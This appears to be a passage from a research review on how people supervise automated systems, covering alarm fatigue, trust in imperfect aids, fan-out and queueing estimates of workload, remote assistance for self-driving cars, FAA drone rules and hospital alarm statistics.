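People are much less likely to ignore alarms when they can check whether the alarms are true. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in which people ran a simulated chemical plant while doing another task. When participants could not check alarms and few alarms were true, they left a large share unanswered, and most participants answered either nearly all alarms or nearly none. This "cry wolf" effect was much smaller when participants could check, even if checking took more effort. But when the researchers made the other task harder, people began ignoring alarms again. Someone supervising several systems usually has a hard task besides answering alarms, or several other tasks.

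Not all studies find that people track reliability this closely. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a 2026 study of road-hazard warnings, describes participants who ignored the warnings whether or not they were highly reliable. It also cites driving-simulator studies in which people complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. Drivers can see the road for themselves, so they may lose little by ignoring a warning.

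### Compliance and reliance

An alerting system gives a supervisor information even when it raises no alert. Researchers call it compliance when the supervisor acts on an alert, and reliance when she relaxes because there is none. For example, a nurse complies when she checks on a patient because of a fall alert, and relies on the system when she finishes her notes because no alert has come.

The psychologist Joachim Meyer proposed around 2001 that compliance (responding to an alert) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert) depend on different errors. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make an alert less likely to be true. Misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less likely to mean that all is well. If a fall detector raises many false alerts but never misses a fall, a nurse should hesitate over each alert but still feel free to work on her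 notes between alerts.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a target centred in the upper part of a screen while checking whether a gauge in the lower part had left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and it was out of range in half of the 80 trials. Some students had a synthesised voice to tell them when the gauge was out of range. The voice was always right for one group. For two others, it was right in 60 per cent of trials and made only one type of error, which the researchers told the students to expect.

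| Help with the gauge | Errors in 80 trials | Average time to report a failure (seconds) | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Perfect voice | 0 | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Voice with false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Voice with misses | 32 misses | 0.88 | 2.61 |

Students whose voice alert gave false alarms were worse and slower at telling failures from normal readings than students with no help. They still agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms, but apparently only after reading the gauge themselves. Students whose alert missed failures responded to true alarms about as fast as those whose alert made no errors, as Meyer's theory predicts.

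The theory was wrong about reliance. The voice that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so the students using it could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on steering whenever the voice was silent. Instead they steered worse than the students with the perfect voice, even in trials without an alarm. False alarms had damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses had damaged only reliance.

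Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more harm than missed events because people notice them at once. A nurse who hurries to Room 412 and finds the patient asleep knows that the alert was wrong. If the system misses a patient who gets up and goes back to bed unharmed, she may never learn of it. They also point out that the group with false alarms heard many more alarms than any other group. These students heard the voice 72 times, compared with eight times for the students whose system missed failures, so some of the harm may have come from interruption rather than distrust. Each group had only eight people.

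Other experiments point the opposite way. In one by Gérard and Manzey (2010), which Schuler describes, the share of true alarms had to fall from 90 to 70 per cent before people followed about a quarter fewer alarms. Reliance fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98 to 93 per cent, which suggests that people were more sensitive to misses. In another, by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. Across the pooled studies, Schuler found no significant difference between the effect of false alarms on compliance and the effect of misses on reliance. It seems fairly safe to say that false alarms do harm beyond the time people spend answering them.

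### When an aid is worse than none

If an unreliable aid can leave people worse off than no aid, there should be a level of reliability below which an aid isn't worth having. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon looked for that level by comparing 35 results from earlier experiments with how well people did unaided. Reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including the times it rightly raises no alert. They estimated that people generally did better with the aid than alone when its reliability was above about 70 per cent, and worse when it was below that. Reliability accounted for 41 per cent of the variation between results, so other things mattered at least as much.

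Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. Their best estimate was 65 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 72, so the studies evidently varied too much to fix a single number. They also looked for a cutoff in positive predictive value and could not find one.

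They wanted the number to judge a program that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead when aircraft may come too close. The program's measured reliability was comfortably above the threshold when they counted the many pairs of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, but below even the bottom of the interval when they excluded those pairs.

When an event is rare, a model can be highly reliable even though most of its alerts are false. The model that checked 1,000 patients was right about 899, so its reliability is 90 per cent, well above the 70 per cent threshold, but 93 per cent of its alerts are false. A program that never raised an alert would be right about 990 patients, or 99 per cent. Laboratory studies generally make events much more common than they are at work, and in the experiment with the joystick and the gauge, failures occurred in half of the trials. A hospital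 therefore cannot treat 70 per cent as the minimum for a sepsis model. Positive predictive value is a better guide to what the nurse will experience, but nobody has established how low it can go.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites evidence that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75 per cent reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reviews studies of alarm systems in which people mostly made the opposite error. They did more of the work themselves than was warranted, and person and system together were often less accurate than the system alone. The two findings are compatible if people respond too weakly to a system's reliability, and so rely too much on bad aids and too little on good ones.

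### Does distrust spread from one system to another?

A supervisor with five systems could judge each on its own record, which researchers call component-specific trust, or form one opinion of them all, which they call system-wide trust. Under system-wide trust, an unreliable fall detector would make nurses slower to answer a reliable sepsis alert.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges while steering a simulated unmanned aircraft. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants behaved as though both aids had the same overall reliability. If a person averages an aid that is always right with one that is right 75 per cent of the time, both will seem to be right about 88 per cent of the time, so the person will trust the better aid too little and the worse one too much.

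With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half of the system, so later experiments reduced its share. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges with aids that were 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Telling people about the aids and giving them feedback improved their performance, but distrust still largely spread across the aids. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges, with one aid that was 70 per cent reliable and seven that were perfect. The unreliable aid's errors also reduced people's use of the seven perfect aids, and false alarms did so more than misses.

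Eight identical gauges on one screen look like a single product, but a ward's systems have different names and do different jobs, so the effect might be weaker there. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, studied dissimilar devices, but only in imagined scenarios. They asked 94 people to picture a flight and then rate their trust in the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screen. About half, chosen at random, pictured a flight on which the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and the rest pictured an uneventful one. The first group gave the unrelated devices lower ratings. A second survey, in which 120 people pictured a trip in a rental car with or without a faulty fuel light, gave a similar result. The only personal characteristic that predicted the loss of trust was how strongly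 people disliked it when automated devices failed. The researchers acknowledge that rating a device on a survey is very different from ignoring its alarm.

Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, measured both people's trust in automation and their use of it. They had 82 students use a simulated smart home to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. The automation made no errors in the first half, then became only 60 per cent reliable in one room. Trust changed for every room when one voice controlled all four, but fell only for the failing room when each room had its own named voice. Both groups reduced their use of the automation only in the unreliable room, so people who heard a single voice distinguished between the rooms more in their behaviour than in their trust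 ratings.

Lopez and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that distrust does not always spread from one system to another. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, and trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others. But they also cite an experiment in which people's distrust spread across four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Looking different is evidently not always enough to prevent this, and separate voices might do more because people treat a voice as a separate character.

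All of these experiments used simulated aids with planned errors, and none used machine learning. On a real ward, some spread of distrust from one system to another would be reasonable. If the fall detector and the sepsis model come from the same vendor and use the same sensors, a bad record for one is some evidence against the other, but it would not justify distrusting a ventilator alarm from a different manufacturer.

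### When ignoring an alert is rational

Answering an alert is worthwhile if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the benefit of acting on a real one, is greater than the burden of responding. For the model with 107 alerts, that probability is about 7 per cent, so the benefit of catching a real case has to be more than about 13 times the burden of responding.

Responding to 107 alerts at three minutes each takes more than five hours and finds eight real cases, or about 40 minutes per case. Most hospitals would gladly spend 40 minutes to catch sepsis early, but not to check a possible interaction between two drugs that the patient has taken together for years under a doctor's supervision. An alert about that interaction may be correct, but acting on it brings no benefit, so under the rule, staff should ignore it however high *p* is.

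Responding to an alert takes time from other work, and how much that matters depends on what else is happening. At 3 a.m. on a quiet ward, a nurse can spend three minutes at a bedside with almost no effect on other patients. At 6.30, with two patients climbing out of bed, the same three minutes could mean that someone falls. A nurse who answers an alert at 3 a.m. and ignores an identical one at 6.30 may be applying the same rule both times. This would also explain why people in the simulated chemical plant ignored more alarms when their other task became harder. Each additional system means that people must put off more work to respond to any one alert, because an alert from one system often arrives while another is waiting.

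The supervisor can also check an alert before acting on it. Suppose a nurse can reliably tell a real alert from a false one by looking at the patient's readings on her phone for 15 seconds. Checking all 107 alerts and then responding fully to the eight real ones takes about 51 minutes instead of more than five hours. Most of that saving disappears if each check takes two minutes, or if the readings don't show whether the alert is real. Checking is often this slow or inconclusive when a machine-learning system sends a score without the readings behind it.

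Some evidence suggests that people move towards this kind of rule with practice. Schuler had 125 people search images for threats while doing a tracking task, with an automated aid whose alarms they could check. Over the session, their responses to the aid came closer to the strategy Schuler had calculated as optimal. In related experiments, participants gave up some accuracy in finding threats to do better at tracking, which made sense given how they were scored. Schuler notes that the optimal strategy still needs testing.

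Alruwaili and colleagues describe alert fatigue as a progressive desensitisation, in which clinicians shift from deliberate judgement to quick rules of thumb, and attribute it to excessive, non-specific or badly timed warnings. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, likewise traces both alert fatigue and low trust to frequent alerts with low specificity. A manager who sees alert fatigue only as a nurse's declining sensitivity may instead send her for retraining to make her more conscientious after she dismisses a true alert.

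The two views make different predictions. If people were worn down, they would respond less after many alerts even when the alerts were accurate, and they would not recover when accuracy improved. If they are judging whether a response is worthwhile, their response should depend more on the share of alerts that are true than on the number of alerts. Schuler's pooled studies fit the second prediction better, since people followed alarms more often when more of them were true. But a purely rational account can't explain why students read a gauge they had no need to read, or why people doubted seven perfect aids because of an imperfect eighth. And a nurse who follows a sensible rule all night can still dismiss a real alert for a patient who needs help.

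Staff who ignore alerts also lose the information they would need to reconsider. If they dismiss every alert from a model without looking, they will not notice when the vendor improves it, or when the hospital moves it to a ward where twice as many of its alerts are true. Applying the rule *pB* > *C* requires an up-to-date value for *p*, which staff at the bedside can get only by continuing to answer some of the alerts.

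## How many systems can one person supervise?

The number varies from job to job. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulator studies in which one operator controlled anywhere from one to 12 unmanned aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how automated the vehicles were. Researchers can estimate the maximum for a particular job from how long each system runs without help, how long the help takes and how long a system can safely wait for it.

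### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of systems one person can supervise at once without performance falling. Roboticists at Brigham Young University in Utah worked out how to estimate it in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back up to that level. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related fan-out to interaction time and the time a robot stays active, and the usual formula is:

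$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a delivery robot runs for nine minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute. While it runs alone, the person has time to help nine others, so the fan-out is nine plus one for the first robot, or 10.

Doubling the time the robot runs alone, from nine minutes to 18, raises the fan-out to 19. Halving the interaction time to 30 seconds instead has the same effect, so a clearer screen can raise the fan-out as much as a better robot can. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use the term neglect tolerance to describe how a robot's autonomy and its interface together determine how much time a person has for other robots.

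The formula assumes that the person does nothing except supervise. For a nurse who spends half her time giving medicines and turning patients, a fan-out of ten would fall to five. The formula also assumes that the systems are alike and that each request arrives just as the person finishes the last one. With ten robots, the person would be busy every minute of the shift, and any two requests that arrived together would put the whole schedule behind.

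### Adding the time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time because people solve complex problems one at a time. When two vehicles need help together, one has to wait. A vehicle also waits when the operator has not noticed that it needs help. If WT is the total of both kinds of waiting, the formula becomes:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If the delivery robots wait two minutes on average before the person gets to them, the fan-out falls from 10 to four.

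To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. Nine were officer cadets or serving officers. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves. The operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated commander. Each person trained for at least 90 minutes, then did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

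Three people used each of four versions of the scheduling software. One version showed the schedule as a table of text, and another drew it as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Operators' failure to notice problems caused 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds while the operator worked on a solution and 35 seconds in a queue behind other aircraft. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left an aircraft circling, and others let one fly into a danger area.

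When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits into the formula, the estimated capacity in the harder session fell by 36 per cent even with the software that fired by itself, and by up to 67 per cent with the other software. The people who received warnings of busy periods struggled most. They spent their spare moments perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

Three people used each version of the software, so the differences between the four versions are uncertain. All 12 people supervised four aircraft, so the estimate of how many they could handle was not tested with other numbers. Waiting also grows as vehicles are added, so waits measured with four aircraft do not apply to a fleet of eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction.

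Hiring more supervisors shortens the queue of known problems, but it helps less with the large share that go unnoticed, such as an aircraft that nobody realises is in trouble. A system that alerts its supervisor, as a self-driving truck does when it stops, brings these problems to the supervisor's attention and adds them to the queue. If many of its alerts are false, though, they lengthen the queue for everything else.

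### Utilisation and queues

Utilisation is the fraction of working time in which a supervisor is busy with demands from the systems. Cummings and Mitchell cite three earlier studies, one of them co-written by Cummings, as evidence that performance gets significantly worse when utilisation exceeds 70 per cent. (The similar figure for the reliability below which an automated aid does more harm than good is a coincidence.)

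Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, helps explain why trouble might start so far below 100 per cent. Suppose each system needs one minute of attention every ten minutes on average. One person with five systems is then busy 50 per cent of the time. If ρ is the utilisation and *s* is the average time a request takes, the average wait before the person starts on a request is:

$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

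Going from five systems to nine gives the person only 80 per cent more work, but it increases the wait from one minute to nine.

| Systems | Utilisation | Average wait if requests keep coming (minutes) | Average wait if a waiting system makes no more requests (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 70% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 90% | 9.0 | 1.6 |

Waits grow this fast because a busy person has little spare time. At 50 per cent utilisation, someone who falls five minutes behind can usually catch up in about ten. At 90 per cent, new requests take up nine minutes of every ten, so catching up takes about 50 minutes, and another burst of requests may arrive in the meantime.

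The formula assumes that requests come at random but at a steady average rate, and that the time each one takes varies at random, with many short requests and a few long ones. It also assumes that one person answers them in order of arrival, without breaks. If every request took exactly one minute, the average wait would be half as long. If requests came in bunches, as they do when a faulty sensor sets off several alerts together, waits would be longer.

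The third column of the table fits a sepsis model, which keeps checking the other patients on a ward while one alert waits for a nurse. The last column fits trucks better, because a stopped truck makes no more requests until someone helps it. In that column, each system runs for nine minutes on average and then stops until it gets its minute of help. The waits are much shorter because delays reduce the number of requests, and a person with nine trucks is busy only 78 per cent of the time. But each truck stands still for 1.6 minutes out of every 11.6 while it waits for an answer.

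Neither version has a sudden jump at 70 per cent. In the simple queue, the average wait is 1.5 minutes at 60 per cent utilisation, 2.3 minutes at 70 and 4 minutes at 80. The right limit on utilisation depends on how long a request can safely wait. Five minutes hardly matters when a warehouse robot's aisle is blocked, but it is far too long when a confused patient is climbing out of bed. Averages understate the risk because some requests wait much longer. At 70 per cent utilisation, roughly one request in six waits more than five minutes, compared with one in 24 at 50 per cent.

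Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it does not distinguish between kinds of work. A person who is busy for 42 minutes in an hour may have solved one long problem or dealt with 84 half-minute interruptions. The interruptions are probably harder because the person has to keep switching between tasks. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure the effect of switching because their software recorded when someone selected an aircraft but not when that person understood its situation.

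Utilisation also doesn't count time spent watching. A remote worker watching video of sleeping patients has a utilisation close to zero but may still tire and lose track of them, so 20 per cent utilisation is not necessarily safer than 50 per cent.

Managers can also easily misuse a 70 per cent limit by applying it to the average over a whole shift. Someone who is busy 35 per cent of the time for 11 hours and 95 per cent of the time for one hour averages 40 per cent. That is well below the limit, but during the busy hour the queue could grow beyond any value in the table.

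### Sharing the systems among a team

Suppose five people supervise 45 systems, each of which needs a minute of attention every ten minutes. If each person has nine systems, requests wait nine minutes on average. If all five share the 45 and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls to about a minute and a half, although everyone is still busy 90 per cent of the time.

The shared team does better because no request waits while anyone is free. When the systems are divided up, one person can have four requests waiting while a colleague has none. Sharing also helps at lower workloads, and would cut the average wait from 2.3 minutes to about 15 seconds if each person had seven systems.

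However, the calculation assumes that everyone can handle every system equally quickly. A nurse already knows her own patients, while a colleague who answers an alert about one of them has to catch up first. At 90 per cent utilisation, the team has little time for this. If catching up added seven seconds to each one-minute request, the 45 systems would produce more work than five people could do, and the queue would grow indefinitely. Sharing therefore suits requests that a newcomer can understand quickly. Where background knowledge matters, each person could keep their own systems and pass on only the requests that have waited longer than, say, a minute.

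### What Waymo's staffing figures reveal

Waymo uses remote assistants to advise its self-driving taxis. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, its chief safety officer declined to say how many people do this work. Later that month, Waymo published a figure and wrote to Senator Edward Markey, who is investigating the industry. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

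Waymo has about 43 cars per assistant. If the whole fleet were on the road, 70 people could give each car at most 1.4 minutes of attention per hour, which rules out the popular suspicion that people secretly drive the cars. Waymo says that its assistants answer specific questions from the cars and that the driving software can reject their advice.

But the ratio does not reveal how hard the assistants work. That depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes, as these hypothetical cases show:

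| Requests from each car | Time per request | Assistants' utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| One every four hours | 30 seconds | 9% |
| One an hour | 1 minute | 71% |
| Two an hour | 1 minute | 143% |

All three cases have 43 cars per assistant, but in the top row the assistants' main problem would be boredom, while in the bottom row they could never keep up. The ratio is uncertain. The 70 assistants include a team that deals with collisions and the police, and some of the 3,000 cars must be charging or parked at any moment. If half the fleet were on the road and 50 assistants answered ordinary requests, each would have 30 cars.

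Team size also matters. If all 70 assistants shared one queue and were busy 71 per cent of the time, fewer than one request in 100 would have to wait, on the same assumptions as before. A lone dispatcher who was just as busy would keep most callers waiting. But a large team loses this advantage when many cars ask for help at once. If a power cut put out the traffic lights across a city and 300 cars asked for help in the same moment, the last cars would wait about four minutes, even if all 70 assistants stopped all other work and each request took a minute.

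The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) is the first detailed account of remote assistance across the self-driving car industry. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their staff step in to help, and all seven companies refused to say. His office wants the number mainly to test how autonomous the cars are, but it would also be needed to calculate the assistants' workload. The report also has no figures for how long requests take. It mentions that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave wrong advice, but not how many other requests that assistant was handling.

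Companies also differ in what they let their staff do, so the same request rate could mean very different workloads. Tesla told Markey that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Driving a car could take minutes where giving advice might take seconds, and the person driving can't answer another car in the meantime. Communication delays add little to the workload. Waymo reported a one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas assistants and 150 for those in the United States. The difference is negligible in a one-minute exchange, although a late picture could lead an assistant to give wrong advice.

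Several companies told Markey that cars are often designed to pull over or otherwise make themselves safe if they cannot reach an assistant in time. This makes a long wait less dangerous for the passengers, but an overloaded assistance centre would leave cars stopped along the road, where they could hold up other traffic.

### Drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is deciding how to regulate people who supervise many drones. Under its current rule for small drones, Part 107, a pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one at a time. The pilot also needs a waiver to fly a drone out of sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight.

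The proposal's limits on active drones apply to a company's whole fleet, not to each person supervising it. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the most aircraft a company could have active under a basic permit: 100 for delivering packages, 25 for aerial surveying and ten for agriculture. A delivery company with 100 drones in the air could have 20 people watching them or two. A company that wanted a larger fleet could apply for an operating certificate, which brings more oversight.

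The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* gives no number of drones per person either. It describes a new job, flight coordinator. The coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene when necessary, but would not need a pilot's certificate. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

Manufacturers might make much of this decision. According to *Part 108 Explained*, a guide by the training company Pilot Institute, a drone's manual would have to state the ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators. A manufacturer should know how long its drone can fly without help, but it knows less about how quickly a particular coordinator can deal with a problem in bad weather, on another company's screens and with other duties. It also has a commercial reason to publish a high ratio, because a drone that needs less supervision costs less to run.

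Pilot Institute also describes proposed limits on working time. Staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with 10 continuous hours of rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. These limits address mental fatigue but not overload.

*The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* (Zoldi) describes a meeting where drone industry panellists criticised the proposal as inconsistent. They said it would let one supervisor oversee a whole fleet in some circumstances but only a single drone in others, even if the drone flew itself. They also said that some public safety agencies, utilities and other large organisations already run hundreds of drones with centralised oversight under waivers. The panellists had an interest in looser rules, and supervisors working under waivers could come close to being overloaded and still have a clean safety record.

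The FAA has not yet settled the matter. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 a draft of the final rule went to the White House office that reviews regulations. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the draft was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

### Remote intensive care

In remote intensive care, nurses and doctors in a control centre follow patients in several hospitals through cameras and live data, and advise the staff at the bedside. In the United States, a remote nurse has commonly covered about 30 to 50 patients and a remote doctor 100 or more. A bedside nurse usually has one or two. The bedside nurse gives the drugs, adjusts the drips and answers most of the alarms, so the remote nurse's caseload doesn't show how many patients one nurse could look after alone.

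A remote nurse's time fills up quickly. If she has 40 patients and reviews each one twice in a 12-hour shift, at five minutes per review, the reviews take 400 minutes, or 56 per cent of the shift. If she also answers 34 alerts, which is fewer than one per patient, and each takes three minutes, the total rises to about 70 per cent.

Her 70 per cent is less worrying than a remote vehicle assistant's, because she can break off a routine review to answer an urgent alert, and most of her work can wait. The danger is that she will give up the reviews on a bad night. A patient who slowly gets worse without setting off an alert may then go unnoticed, like the aircraft that circled in the simulator because nobody remembered them.

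## How many alerts do hospital staff receive, and how do they respond?

Most alerts in a hospital come from bedside monitors or from the electronic health record. A monitor sounds an alarm when a reading such as blood pressure leaves a set range, or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. The record displays a message, for example when a doctor orders two drugs that interact. Many hospitals also use predictive models, which estimate a patient's risk of a condition such as sepsis. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, cautions against treating findings about monitor alarms as direct evidence about record alerts. The two kinds of alert differ in urgency and in who can change their settings.

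### Alarms from bedside monitors

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm from five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients. Most were silent text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two such patients would hear an alarm from one of them about every four minutes, as well as those from neighbouring beds. A nurse who notices a silent message also has to decide whether it matters.

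Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the patient's other signals recorded at the same time. For example, they counted an alarm as false if the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but the blood pressure trace still showed a pulse. They judged 88.8 per cent of the alarms to be false. Even true alarms rarely called for treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to treat.

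Some of these false alarms came from the monitors' software, which miscounted heartbeats when the signal was weak in some leads and misread the rhythms of patients with pacemakers. The hospital had also changed the alert for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, from the manufacturer's default of a silent message to an audible alarm. As a result, patients with persistent atrial fibrillation kept setting off alarms for a condition their nurses already knew about.

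Other counts from critical care range from fewer than 70 to nearly 300 alarms per patient per day. *A descriptive investigation of alarm activation* covers an intensive care unit and a cardiac unit. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units*, a 2024 study from Germany, compares two ordinary units with two temporary ones for COVID-19 patients. *Towards a Quieter ICU* reports 635,717 audible alarms over 2,261 patient-days at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands, or about 281 per patient per day.

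| Study | Unit | Alarms per patient or bed per day |
|---|---|---|
| *A descriptive investigation of alarm activation* | Intensive care | 67 |
| | Cardiac | 98 |
| *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* | Surgical and medical intensive care | 123 each |
| | COVID-19 intensive care | 142 and 157 |
| Drew and colleagues | Intensive care, audible only | 187 |
| *Towards a Quieter ICU* | Intensive care, audible only | 281 |

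Hospitals set different alarm limits and researchers count different things, so the range does not mean that nurses in Leiden face four times as many alarms as those in the first unit. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. The German study found 23 per cent more alarms in the COVID-19 units, where technical alarms, such as those for a disconnected heart lead, roughly doubled.

Alarms are just as frequent in emergency departments. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found 396,011 alarms in three Swedish departments during October and November 2023, or 10 to 18 per nurse per hour. About 85 per cent were technical, meaning that a sensor had probably come loose or lost its signal.

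Many alarms also end before anyone could reach the patient. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87 per cent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). The most alarms for one baby in a single hour was 201.

The share of nonactionable alarms (false ones, and true ones that need no response) has stayed high. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, gives 72 to 99 per cent for older studies and up to 94 per cent for newer syntheses. At Leiden, 88.7 per cent of the alarms for low blood oxygen were nonactionable. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) gives a more encouraging figure: 28.6 per cent of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three US hospitals were true. But the alarms come from a public dataset for testing software, so the percentage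 may not match what nurses on those units encounter.

### How quickly nurses respond

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to learn whether nonactionable alarms slow nurses down. Up to six small cameras in each room covered the monitor, the child, and every door and window. The researchers measured response time from the start of an alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in, using only alarms that began when no clinician was in the room. In intensive care, 87.1 per cent of alarms for clinical conditions were nonactionable, compared with 99 per cent on the general ward.

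For each alarm, the researchers counted the nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours, then used a statistical model to estimate the average response time.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care (minutes) | General ward (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

The modelled times roughly double or triple from top to bottom, but the ward's raw data don't show such a consistent increase. The median response took 8.3 minutes after 80 or more nonactionable alarms, slightly less than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. Only the longer waits increased. A quarter of responses took more than 57.6 minutes in the highest group, compared with 17.8 minutes in the lowest.

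The main weakness of the study by Bonafide and colleagues is that it had too few nurses and children to adjust for workload. A very sick child sets off more alarms and also gives the nurse more to do, so she might be slow because she is busy. The researchers also counted only previous alarms from the same child. A nurse who has repeatedly found a baby kicking off his sensor has good reason to take her time with his next alarm. That looks more like the response matching seen in laboratories than like fatigue, but the researchers could not distinguish the two.

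A larger study by the same group found that fewer than 1 per cent of alarms were actionable and that nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that factors besides the alarms affected the response, including how long the nurse had been working, how serious the child's condition was, the number of patients per nurse, and physical and mental fatigue.

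Staff in the Swedish emergency departments appear to respond much faster. They confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms per hour was associated with a one-second delay in confirming severe alarms, while for less severe ones, about five extra alarms per hour were associated with the same delay. But staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button on the monitor, which they can do without examining the patient. Emergency staff are also usually closer to their patients than a nurse on a ward with separate rooms. At Leiden, the median response to actionable alarms took 8.2 minutes, and in most cases staff then gave the patient more oxygen.

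The fast Swedish responses to severe alarms suggest that staff distinguish between types of alarm, and that many minor alarms need not make them ignore a severe one. But Johansson and colleagues did not know which alarms were true, so they could not check whether staff missed any patient who was getting worse.

### Alerts in the electronic record

Record alerts are less frequent than alarms, but they often stop a doctor's work until the doctor responds. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a study in which each critical care patient generated about 100 record alerts a day. It cites another in which a large academic health system showed inpatient staff 53,106 interrupting alerts in a month, which took about 71 hours of staff time. That is under five seconds per alert, so either the alerts needed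 very little time or staff were not reading them. The 71-hour estimate excludes the time it takes to resume the interrupted task.

Hospital staff override most medication alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found an average override rate of 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that a Canadian hospital record system showed staff 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, and that staff overrode 98 per cent of them.

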